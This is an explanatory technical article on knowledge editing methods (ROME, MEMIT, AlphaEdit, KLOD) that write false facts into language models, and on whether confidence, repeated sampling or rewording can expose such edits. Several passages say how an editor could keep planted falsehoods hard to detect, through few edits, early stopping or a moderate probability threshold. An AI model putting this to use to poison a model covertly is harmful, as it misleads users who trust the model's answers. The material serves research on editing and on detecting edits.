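# False facts inserted by knowledge editing: how confident, how consistent and how detectable they are

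## How is a false fact written into a language model?

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers set during training. An unedited model completes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". After an edit, it answers "Rome", even when the question is reworded, while most of its other behaviour stays the same. Editing is useful because facts go out of date, models learn false ones, and retraining a large model to correct one fact is far too expensive. Researchers have also used editing as an experiment. Writing a false fact where they think a network stores the true one, and checking whether the answer changes, is a good test of their idea.

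The same tools can make a model state a falsehood. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and warned that people could use it to add misinformation. One edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics card in the small model they used. Someone who later queries or downloads the model gets no notice of the edit. Whether they could detect it depends on what it changes inside the network.

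In knowledge editing, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the old object, here Paris, with a new object, such as Rome. The altered triple is called the edited fact.

### From the prompt to the answer

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Each token in the prompt has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the model updates at every layer. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in most of the early editing experiments, has 48 layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's hidden state, and a feed-forward network adds a result computed from that token's state alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into the next-token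 probabilities.

The model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt roughly as follows. In the early layers, attention gathers the parts of the name at its last token, "Tower". Feed-forward networks in the following layers add information about the tower, such as its location. Later, attention carries the relevant information to the end of the prompt, where "Paris" becomes the most likely next token.

Editors intervene in the middle of that route. A feed-forward network consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn the hidden state into a vector k. The second matrix, W, multiplies that vector, and the product Wk is what the layer adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory: k is the key vector, which acts as the address of a fact, and Wk is the value vector, which carries the information found at that address.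 (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, which are unrelated.)

A matrix can act as a memory that returns a stored value when it multiplies the matching key. In the ideal case, the keys k₁, k₂ and so on all have length one and are at right angles to each other. The matrix W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, where kᵀ is the key written as a row, then returns exactly v₁ when it multiplies k₁, because all the other terms are zero. A real layer has to handle far more keys than it has dimensions, so the keys overlap and the matrix can only approximate the values, with the smallest total squared error. This overlap causes most of the side effects of editing.

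### The steps of ROME

ROME is one of the locate-and-edit methods, which pick the layers thought to hold a fact and compute a small change to their weights. Meng and colleagues chose the layer using causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. In the third, they kept the noise but reset a single hidden state to its value from the normal run, to see how much of the lost probability came back. Resetting the state at the subject's last token around layer 15 restored 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the loss. Most of this effect came through the feed-forward networks, since restoring their outputs at that token over ten consecutive layers recovered 6.6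 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. ROME therefore edits one feed-forward network in the middle of the model, at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

Individual cases can differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, not the last. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) also warns, more generally, that the layer where these methods write need not be the layer where the model stores the fact. This matters less for detecting edits than for a theory of memory, since any mark on the weights will be where the editor wrote.

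After the layer is chosen, ROME computes the key by running the subject through the model behind a set of short random prefixes and averaging the inputs to W at the subject's last token. The prefixes make the key work in different contexts. This step doesn't use the relation, so the key represents the Eiffel Tower and not its location. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the same subject produced very similar activations in quite different sentences in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the edited matrix receives nearly the same key whatever one asks about the tower.

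ROME next looks for a value vector z that would make the model produce the new object if it replaced the layer's output at the subject's last token. The weights don't change at this stage. ROME finds z by gradient descent on a loss with two terms. One is −log P(new object), averaged over prompts with random prefixes, which falls as "Rome" becomes more probable. The other penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. The second term can't be negative, so the search stops early only if the new object's probability, taken as a geometric mean over the prefixes, is at least about 95 per cent (e to the power −0.05 is 0.951).

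What remains is to change W so that the key k retrieves the wanted value v. Many matrices would do that. ROME takes the one that adds the least squared error on the keys already in the memory, and this problem has an exact solution:

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here ΔW is the update matrix, which ROME adds to W. The residual r = v − Wk is the difference between the target value v and the value Wk that the old weights produce. C describes which directions the layer's keys usually occupy. It is the sum of k kᵀ over many keys (an uncentred covariance), and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected while the model processed Wikipedia articles. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale of the update.

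Minimising the squared error under the condition (W + ΔW)k = v gives ΔW C = λkᵀ for some unknown vector λ, so ΔW = λkᵀC⁻¹. Since ΔWk must equal r, λ = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k).

Now feed the edited matrix some other key x. The extra output is ΔWx = αr, with

α = kᵀC⁻¹x / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Every key that the edit touches moves along the direction of r, and only the amount differs. At the edited key, α is 1. Verma and colleagues use the ratio α to measure how much of an edit reaches the key for the same subject in another language.

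### An edit in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of components, but two are enough to illustrate this. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let the subject's key be k = (1, 0) and the wanted value be v = (0, 2).

Before the edit, the memory returns Wk = (1, 0), so the residual r is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). Since C is the identity, the formula simplifies to r kᵀ/(kᵀk), the version some papers print. Here kᵀk is 1, so the update matrix has the rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). Multiplying the edited matrix by k = (1, 0) gives (0, 2), as intended.

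An unrelated key, x = (0.6, 0.8), has an overlap of α = 0.6 with the edited key, so its output shifts by 0.6 times the residual, or (−0.6, 1.2). This moves the output from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2), which with these particular numbers is exactly the value meant for the edited key. Usually the output would move only part of the way, but always in the direction of the edit. The output for a key at right angles to the edited one, (0, 1), does not change.

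The example also shows how C makes ROME change the outputs for keys in common directions less, and those for keys in some less common directions more. Suppose the two components tend to be large together in ordinary text, so that C has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Then x lies close to a common direction, and its share of the edit falls from 0.6 to 0.12. But the output for the key (0, 1), which the edit previously left unchanged, now changes by −0.6 times the residual.

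### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time and soon breaks down when applied repeatedly to the same model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found that in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME worked well for ten facts but was getting worse by 32. The paper introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads each over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). MEMIT is still commonly studied. For example, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it as the representative locate-and-edit method.

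For every fact, MEMIT first looks for a hidden state at the last of these layers that would make the model give the new object. It then works upwards. At layer 3 it asks the feed-forward network to supply one sixth of the difference between the wanted hidden state and the present one, at layer 4 one fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each layer it runs the model again to collect fresh keys and hidden states, because a change in one layer alters the input to all the layers above. Within a single layer the update is

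ΔW = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K are the keys of all the facts in the batch and the columns of R are their residuals at that layer.

ROME makes the edited key return exactly the wanted value, whereas MEMIT balances the error on the new facts against the error on the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with the same single fact, MEMIT's formula would write half the residual, and the edited key would return (0.5, 1) instead of (0, 2). The balance depends on the size of C, which MEMIT multiplies by a weight, typically 15,000. In ROME's formula such a weight would cancel out. With small numbers of edits, ROME carries over better to rewordings than MEMIT but damages neighbouring facts slightly more. Meng and colleagues suggest that the exact constraint is the reason.

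AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, deals with that damage differently. Its authors collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, stack them in a matrix K₀, and look for directions that none of these keys occupies. Such directions form what mathematicians call the null space. A projection matrix P strips from any vector everything outside it. If one multiplies an update by P before adding it to the weights, the preserved keys produce zero extra output, however large the update. The resulting formula is

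ΔW = R KᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K KᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and Kₚ holds the keys of facts from earlier rounds of editing, which the method also tries to leave intact. In the first round that term drops out.

In practice, hardly any direction is completely unused by the preserved keys, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how strongly those keys use it, is no more than 0.01. The sampled facts are therefore protected very well, but not completely. The protection also limits the edit, which can act on its own key only through the part of that key that lies in the free directions. The two-dimensional example has no free direction, because with C as the identity the keys fill the whole plane, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could write nothing there. The method relies on real layers being wide enough to have free directions.

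Other editors, such as MEND and MALMEN, use meta-learning, in which researchers train a separate network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change of weights. These methods have no closed formula like those above, so results that depend on the algebra of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit may not hold for them.

### What counts as a successful edit

Two datasets supply most of the test cases. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper, contains 21,919 false statements. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings of the statement, ten prompts about neighbours (other organisations based in Ankara, which the edited model should still place there), and some openings for free text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". Meng and colleagues chose near neighbours deliberately, because their keys are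 likely to lie close to the edited key, which makes the edit most likely to affect them.

The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is older and consists of questions with true answers. In a typical record, the question is what year the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned, and the answer to insert is 1958. Each question has a paraphrase, and a randomly chosen, unrelated question tests for side effects. Results on zsRE therefore show how well a method inserts correct answers, often ones the model previously got wrong. They are weaker evidence about planted falsehoods than CounterFact results, and zsRE's test for side effects is easier to pass than CounterFact's.

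Efficacy measures whether an edit worked, but its definition depends on the benchmark. On CounterFact it is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one. On zsRE it is the share after which the new object is the model's top answer. The two measures can differ widely. If an edit from "Paris" to "Rome" leaves "Rome" with a probability of 2 per cent, "Paris" with 1 per cent and some third word with 40 per cent, it succeeds by the first definition and fails by the second. Unedited models can also score above zero by the first definition. GPT-2 XL, before any editing, assigns a higher probability to the false object than to the true one in 22 per cent of CounterFact records.

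The paraphrase score, which many papers call generalisation, applies the same test to the rewordings. Specificity measures whether the edit left other facts unchanged. On CounterFact, it is the share of neighbour prompts for which the model still gives the true object a higher probability than the new one, and on zsRE, it is the model's accuracy on the unrelated question.

The CounterFact scores below are percentages, all based on the comparison of two probabilities. The GPT-2 XL scores come from the ROME paper, the GPT-J scores from the MEMIT paper, and the Llama 3 scores from Fang and colleagues.

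| Model and edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, one fact at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME, 10,000 facts in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 facts at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
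| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

A single ROME edit does nearly what it is meant to do and lowers the score on neighbouring facts by less than three points. The test checks which of two words the model ranks higher, so a model damaged enough to rank them at random will pass half the time. ROME's score of about 50 per cent with 10,000 facts therefore does not mean that half the edits worked. AlphaEdit's specificity score in Llama 3 fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent, although the method is supposed to leave existing knowledge alone.

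Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit experiments and got almost the same three scores at 2,000 edits. Among the other models they tried, efficacy was 99.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B but ended below 50 per cent on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because those two architectures differ from the ones the method assumes. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was close to 50 per cent in all four models they tested at that length, though GPT-J was back at 97.8 per cent by 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. The edited models often wrote incoherent text, and they could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused it. This happened even when the scores were excellent, so a model with high efficacy can still be obviously broken. Someone who wanted edits to go unnoticed would probably change one fact or a handful, rather than several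 thousand.

### What an examiner has to work with

Efficacy compares two words. A broader measure of how sure a model is uses the whole distribution, and this is next-token entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary and p(t) is its probability of coming next. If one token has all the probability, H is zero. If ten tokens share it equally, H is log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. A model with 95 per cent on "Rome" and the remaining 5 per cent spread evenly over fifty other tokens has an entropy of about 0.39, less than the 0.69 of a model torn equally between Rome and Paris. Entropy does not depend on which token is on top, so a model that is sure of Paris and one that is equally sure of Rome get the same figure. Nor should one confuse it with the "generation entropy" in many editing papers, which measures how repetitive a model's written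 text is.

An examiner needs access to the model's token probabilities to calculate the entropy H. The user of a chat product sees only answers. She can ask again, rephrase, switch languages or ask about related matters, but she has to estimate the model's confidence from how often it gives the same answer. Some interfaces also return probabilities. She can calculate H directly if these cover the full vocabulary, or approximate it if they cover only the top few tokens.

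Most outside users of a commercial system cannot see its hidden states. To see them, an examiner needs the developer's help or a copy of the model to run. Anyone with a copy, such as a person who downloads an open model from a stranger, also has the edited weights and can use them to produce the answers, the probabilities and the hidden states at will.

Access to a model's weights is most informative when the weights from before the edit are available too. This is realistic when the suspect model is a modified version of a published one and the original is still available. Having the original also helps when the weights can't be inspected. Sun and colleagues, who study attackers trying to recover edits, distinguish a "white-box" attacker, who has both sets of weights and knows the editing method and its settings, from a "gray-box" attacker, who has only the two models' raw output scores for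 the next token. The gray-box attacker can see that an answer has changed only if he asks the right question. The white-box attacker can subtract one set of weights from the other to get ΔW, and Sun and colleagues show that he can often recover the edited subject from it.

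## Does the edited model state the falsehood with confidence?

An edited model usually states the falsehood with confidence. Right after a single edit with a strong method, a model asked the edited question once gives the new object a probability close to 100 per cent, well above the level at which it recalls ordinary facts from the same benchmark. Weaker methods and large batches of edits often leave the probability far lower, and the editor can also deliberately aim for a lower one.

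### Measured probabilities

Besides efficacy, Meng and colleagues reported the average difference between the probabilities of the new object and the old one. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the old object a probability 4.8 percentage points higher on average across the CounterFact test records. After a ROME edit, the new object's probability was 97.9 points higher. Since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent, the new object's must have averaged at least 97.9 per cent and the old one's no more than about 1 per cent. In GPT-J, the difference after editing was 99.4 points. On rewordings of the edited statement, it was smaller, at 62.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 74.1 in GPT-J.

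These figures don't show how confident a model normally is about a fact. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time and compared the average probability of the new object with the probability with which the unedited model recalled facts it had learnt in training. One of their three editors, EMMET, is a version of ROME that can insert several facts at once. The table gives percentages, and its last column comes from an experiment with a shorter search, described below.

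| Editor and model | Ordinary fact, unedited model | Edited fact | Edited fact, search stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET, GPT-2 XL | 39 | 98 | 47 |
| EMMET, Llama 2 7B | 52 | 92 | 59 |
| EMMET, Llama 3 8B | 49 | 99 | 61 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 39 | 98 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 52 | 84 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 49 | 75 | 33 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 39 | 65 | 14 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 52 | 75 | 41 |
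| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 49 | 77 | 41 |

Gupta and colleagues write that facts edited with AlphaEdit or EMMET have a probability of 98 to 99 per cent. Their measurements support this for EMMET in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 and for AlphaEdit in GPT-2 XL, but not for AlphaEdit in the two Llama models. Even so, with every editor, the average probability of edited facts was at least 23 percentage points above that of ordinary recall. An average of 75 per cent could mean that three in four edits are near certain and the fourth failed, or that nearly all of them are around 75 per cent.

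The difference in next-token entropy is also large. If one token has 98 per cent of the probability, the entropy is at most about 0.31 nats, even if the other 2 per cent is spread evenly over the remaining 50,000 or so tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If a true answer comes top with 39 per cent, the entropy is at least 1.07 nats, because no other token can have more than 39 per cent.

### How confident is a model about ordinary facts?

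The baseline of 39 to 52 per cent depends on the choice of facts. CounterFact contains many obscure ones, and *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) found that unedited models could not recall about half of the knowledge in editing benchmarks. Across CounterFact, GPT-2 XL favours the true object over the false one by only 4.8 points, so Gupta and colleagues' average of 39 per cent probably covers only facts that the model gets right. The average was 27.0 per cent for the 1,000 correctly completed prompts in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, so the baseline for a single model can differ by about 12 points between sets of prompts.

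A low probability need not mean that the model is uncertain about the fact. A sentence about where Gazi University has its headquarters can continue with "Ankara", but also with "Turkey" or "the", and a model that has learned the fact well will divide its probability among them. An edit lowers the probability of these harmless continuations as well as that of the old object. This is why a probability of 98 per cent for the new object looks odd on such an open-ended sentence. It may look normal on a question with one short, famous answer, such as Paris, because an unedited model could well give Paris just as high a probability. The published averages don't separate these cases.

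Gupta and colleagues regard the high probabilities as overfitting. They argue that a model with tens of thousands of tokens to choose from shouldn't put nearly all the probability on one token for every edited fact. They suspect this overfitting is one reason models lose general abilities after many edits.

### Why the probability overshoots

The cause is the search for the value vector, the first stage of a locate-and-edit method. The main term of its loss is −log P(new object), which keeps falling as the probability rises. If the model starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent on "Rome", the loss is 6.9. When "Rome" reaches 39 per cent, GPT-2 XL's ordinary level in the table, it is probably already the top answer, but the loss is still 0.94, nearly twenty times the value at which ROME stops early. At 50 per cent no other token can be more probable, but the loss is still 0.69, so the search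 continues.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) derives the gradient of this kind of loss. Let p be the probability of the new object and z its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The derivative of −log p with respect to z is p − 1, so each step of gradient descent pushes the score up with a strength proportional to 1 − p. The push is half as strong at 50 per cent as it was near zero, and one twentieth as strong at 95 per cent, but it never stops entirely or changes direction. The loss also pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability, whether the token is the old object or a harmless alternative.

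The second term in ROME's objective doesn't cap the model's confidence in the false fact, because it restrains the vector only through its effect on a different prompt. The usual settings also limit the vector's size, but none of them depends on how confidently the model recalls its other facts.

The second stage writes the vector into the weights, and the method determines how much of the confidence is kept. ROME and EMMET require the weights to reproduce the vector exactly, so the edited model keeps almost all of the near-certainty reached in the search. MEMIT's edit produces only part of the residual, which probably explains its lower averages. AlphaEdit doesn't force an exact match either, and its results range from 75 to 98 per cent.

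If the search causes the high confidence, a shorter search should produce less confident edits. Gupta and colleagues tested this with a rule they call most-probable early stopping, which ends the search as soon as the new object is the most probable token on every prompt used in the search. Continuing could raise the object's probability but not its rank. With this rule, the average probabilities fell to between 33 and 61 per cent for EMMET and AlphaEdit, roughly the range of ordinary recall. For MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, the average fell to 14 per cent, less than half the ordinary level.

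The edits didn't need the extra confidence to work. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, AlphaEdit's efficacy in Llama 3, measured by comparing the new object with the old, was 88.4 per cent with early stopping and 72.7 per cent without. Early stopping raised efficacy in eight of the nine combinations of editor and model. The exception was MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, where efficacy fell from 94.0 to 91.4 per cent. Early stopping also cut the time per edit by 39 to 76 per cent, so someone who wants an edit to be hard to detect has little reason not to use it.

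### Edits that succeed without confidence

High efficacy is poor evidence of confidence. When Meng and colleagues tested MEND on GPT-2 XL, its efficacy was 99.1 per cent, almost the same as ROME's, but the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 70.9 percentage points, compared with 97.9 for ROME. KE, an older editor that also relies on a separately trained network, had an efficacy of 84.3 per cent but an average difference of only 33.9 points.

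With large batches, the new object often fails to become the top answer. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) call such failed edits UnderEdit in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*. They inserted 1,000 CounterFact facts in one batch, repeated this with two other sets of facts, and scored the results by both definitions of efficacy. PMET, a method related to MEMIT, searches for suitable attention and feed-forward outputs separately.

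| Model and method, one pass | New object beats old (%) | New object is top answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 92.7 | 79.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 57.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 98.0 | 91.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, PMET | 97.0 | 94.3 |

The discrepancy is serious in GPT-2 XL and small in GPT-J. Baghel and colleagues trace it to the second stage of the edit. The search finds a hidden state that would produce the new object, but the changed weights only approximate that state. To measure the shortfall, they compare the new object's perplexity (for a single token, one divided by its probability) under the ideal state and under the edited weights. The average difference was 1.2 in GPT-J with MEMIT and over 11,000 in GPT-2 XL. In at least some cases, then, the edited model still gave the new object almost no probability, though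 a few very bad cases can dominate such an average.

The proposed remedy is to run the procedure again on the edited model, starting from where the previous pass ended. After four passes, MEMIT made the new object the top answer for 99.7 per cent of the facts in GPT-2 XL, and PMET reached 99.3 per cent after ten. Repetition can also badly damage a model. In Llama 2, a second pass of MEMIT cut the share of facts with the new object as the top answer from 91.7 to 14.3 per cent. The new object still ranked above the old one in 79.0 per cent of cases, which count as successes under the weaker definition.

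Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, found much lower confidence when they changed the form of the question. They edited Llama 3.2 3B to give household objects unusual uses, places or properties, such as a butter knife used to tighten flathead screws. They then asked multiple-choice questions with five lettered options: the old answer, the new one and three distractors. The figures below are the average probability of the new answer's letter, in per cent, where guessing would give 20.

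| Editor | Before editing | After 1 edit | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 14 | 37 | 33 | 29 |
| MEMIT | 14 | 40 | 31 | 22 |
| ROME | 14 | 33 | 25 | 23 |
| MEND | 14 | 34 | 24 | 23 |

Even after a single edit, most of the probability was on options other than the new answer. With AlphaEdit, the method that Reddy and Kuo analysed most closely, some probability often stayed on the old answer, and the other options gained a little as unrelated edits accumulated. By 100 edits, three of the four methods were barely above chance. Yet after 50 edits in sequence, all four scored between 86 and 93 per cent on direct questions about the edited facts. Both results can be true if the new answer usually ranks first by a narrow margin.

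The contrast with ROME's 98 per cent probably comes more from the test than from the household objects. The search raises the probability of particular words after a particular prompt, whereas the multiple-choice test measures the probability of a letter such as D. To choose that letter, the model has to match the edited information to one of the options, which the edit never trained it to do. Reddy and Kuo also used a small model and commonsense facts, which may be harder to edit than a fact such as a country's capital. Their results show that confidence can fail to carry over to another format, but they don't measure how sure the model would be when completing the edited sentence itself.

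Some edits raise the entropy of the next-token distribution. This happens, for example, when the model was nearly certain of the old object and the edit makes the new one only modestly more probable than the alternatives.

### Confidence as a setting

KLOD, the method that Jeong and colleagues propose, lets the editor choose how probable the new object should become. It is a form of fine-tuning, so gradient descent changes one feed-forward matrix directly, without first searching for a value vector. The loss for the new object is

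max(0, logit(α) − logit(p)), with logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)),

where α is the chosen threshold. If α is 85 per cent and the new object has 50, the loss is 1.73. Once p reaches 85 per cent the loss is zero, and this term stops pushing. Two further terms keep the relative probabilities of all the other tokens, and the model's predictions within the prompt, close to what they were before the edit.

Jeong and colleagues inserted 3,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct at different probability thresholds (α). They measured reliability (how often the new object is the top answer), generalisation (the same for rewordings) and locality (how often predictions on unrelated prompts stay the same). Reliability was low with α below 40 per cent. Most edits succeeded above 50 per cent, since a token with more than half the probability must be the top answer. Higher thresholds improved generalisation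 but reduced locality. At 85 per cent, reliability was 99.7, generalisation 47.4 and locality 44.8. At nearly 100 per cent, generalisation rose to 62.4 and locality fell to 19.5.

Raising the threshold doesn't always harm other facts. In a smaller test with 500 zsRE facts, raising it from 75 to 95 per cent lifted generalisation from 85.0 to 89.8 and left locality at 88.6. Capping the probability does little by itself to protect other facts. On CounterFact, with the two preserving terms removed, locality was 2.0 per cent with the threshold and 1.9 with ordinary fine-tuning.

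KLOD's threshold and Gupta and colleagues' early stopping apply to quite different editing methods, and both lower an edit's confidence without making it fail. Someone could set α at 55 per cent, close to the level at which Llama 2 recalls ordinary facts, and most of the edits should still succeed. A search for suspiciously high probabilities would then miss them. On CounterFact, at least, the edited model would probably produce the new object less reliably when the question is reworded.

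## Would asking again or rewording the question expose it?

Asking an edited model the same question again rarely exposes a confident edit, because the model gives the same false answer nearly every time. Rewording the question produces a different answer for some edited facts, and asking whether the inserted statement is true does so for many more. Neither method is a tested detector yet, because researchers have hardly measured how often the model also changes its answers about unedited facts.

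### How repeated sampling flags errors

Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. A model's sampling consistency is how often those answers agree. Some detectors of hallucinations (false statements that a model produces fluently) ask the model the same question perhaps ten times and flag the answer if the samples disagree.

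Comparing the exact words would overstate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by computing the entropy over meanings, which they call semantic entropy. Their method first samples a set of answers. A smaller language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities within each group and computes

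SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the groups c and p(c) is the total probability of the answers in a group. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats, but the semantic entropy is only 0.33, because the first two answers form one group with a probability of 0.9.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. A simpler version that only counts the samples in each group did about as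 well, so the method also works on a chat product that doesn't show its probabilities.

Sampling consistency and semantic entropy both depend on a model's wrong answers varying. Farquhar and colleagues target answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. They call such errors confabulations and distinguish them from consistent errors learned from erroneous data. (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead uses "confabulation" for errors that recur however the question is phrased.) A strong edit produces consistent errors.

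### The same question ten times

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The first row is an edited fact with a probability of 98 per cent, about what the strongest editors achieve. The second is an edited fact for which the editor deliberately aimed for 55 per cent. The third is a true fact that the model has learned only weakly.

| Answer | Probability | Alternatives | Chance that ten samples all give it | Entropy (nats) |
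|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, strong edit | 98% | one at 2% | 82% | 0.10 |
| False, moderate edit | 55% | one at 45% | 0.3% | 0.69 |
| True, weakly known | 40% | six at 10% each | 0.01% | 1.75 |

The 82 per cent is 0.98 to the tenth power. A detector with any threshold between 0.10 and 1.75 nats would pass the strongly edited falsehood and flag the truth.

The moderate edit varies from sample to sample, so a strict detector might flag it. But the detector would also flag true facts that the model recalls with the same probability, and the average probability for ordinary facts on CounterFact is 39 to 52 per cent. Lowering an edit's probability to avoid a search for near-certain answers therefore makes the edit less consistent, but no easier to tell from an ordinary uncertain fact.

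Detectors also miss repeated errors in unedited models. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12 per cent of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy to questions that the same model could answer correctly. Switching to another kind of detector may not help. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared four main families of error detector and found that all did much worse on repeated errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also found repeated errors harder to detect, whether the detector used agreement between samples or a signal within a single run.

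The usual advice for such errors is to consult sources outside the model. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports a medical question on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, and recommends checking such answers against external knowledge. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also describes outside evidence as the most direct test when a model has stored a wrong fact. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) suggests knowledge editing as one remedy, although an edit can itself create this kind of error.

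### A sampling test on edited models

No published study seems to have run semantic entropy itself on facts edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The nearest is by Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, who combined repeated sampling with rewording. For each fact they wrote several paraphrases of the question and sampled several answers to each. They then measured how much the answers varied within one wording and how much their meaning drifted between wordings, and took the average of the two as the total uncertainty U. Their main result is the relative change caused by the edit,

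ΔU = (U after − U before) / U before.

Editing raised uncertainty in every combination of method, dataset and model tested. The three locate-and-edit methods raised it by 12 to 86 per cent across three datasets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. ROME on zsRE raised it by 57 per cent in Llama 2 7B, and AlphaEdit by 31 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning and MEND also raised it.

This is compatible with the near-certainty of edited answers, because the two measure different things. A model can give the first token of the new object a probability of 98 per cent and still vary in what it writes next, and half of the uncertainty measure comes from differences between wordings. A large relative increase can also leave uncertainty low if it started low. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) also concluded, in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, that editing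 makes predictions less confident. But underconfidence usually means confidence lower than the model's accuracy would justify, and an underconfident model can still give the same answer in most samples.

Using ΔU to detect edits requires the model from before the edit, and anyone who has that can simply compare the two models' answers. Gu and colleagues report averages, not the share of edited facts that a given threshold would catch or the share of unedited ones it would wrongly flag. Their main results combine the two kinds of variation, so readers can't tell how much of the increase a user would see by repeating a single question.

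### Different wordings

Repeating a question only shows how the model divides its probability among answers to that exact wording. Rewording it tests whether the edit carries over to other prompts. An edited model can give the false answer almost every time to the original wording and still not give it when the question is reworded. If it gives its pre-edit answer instead, that suggests the old fact is still in the weights.

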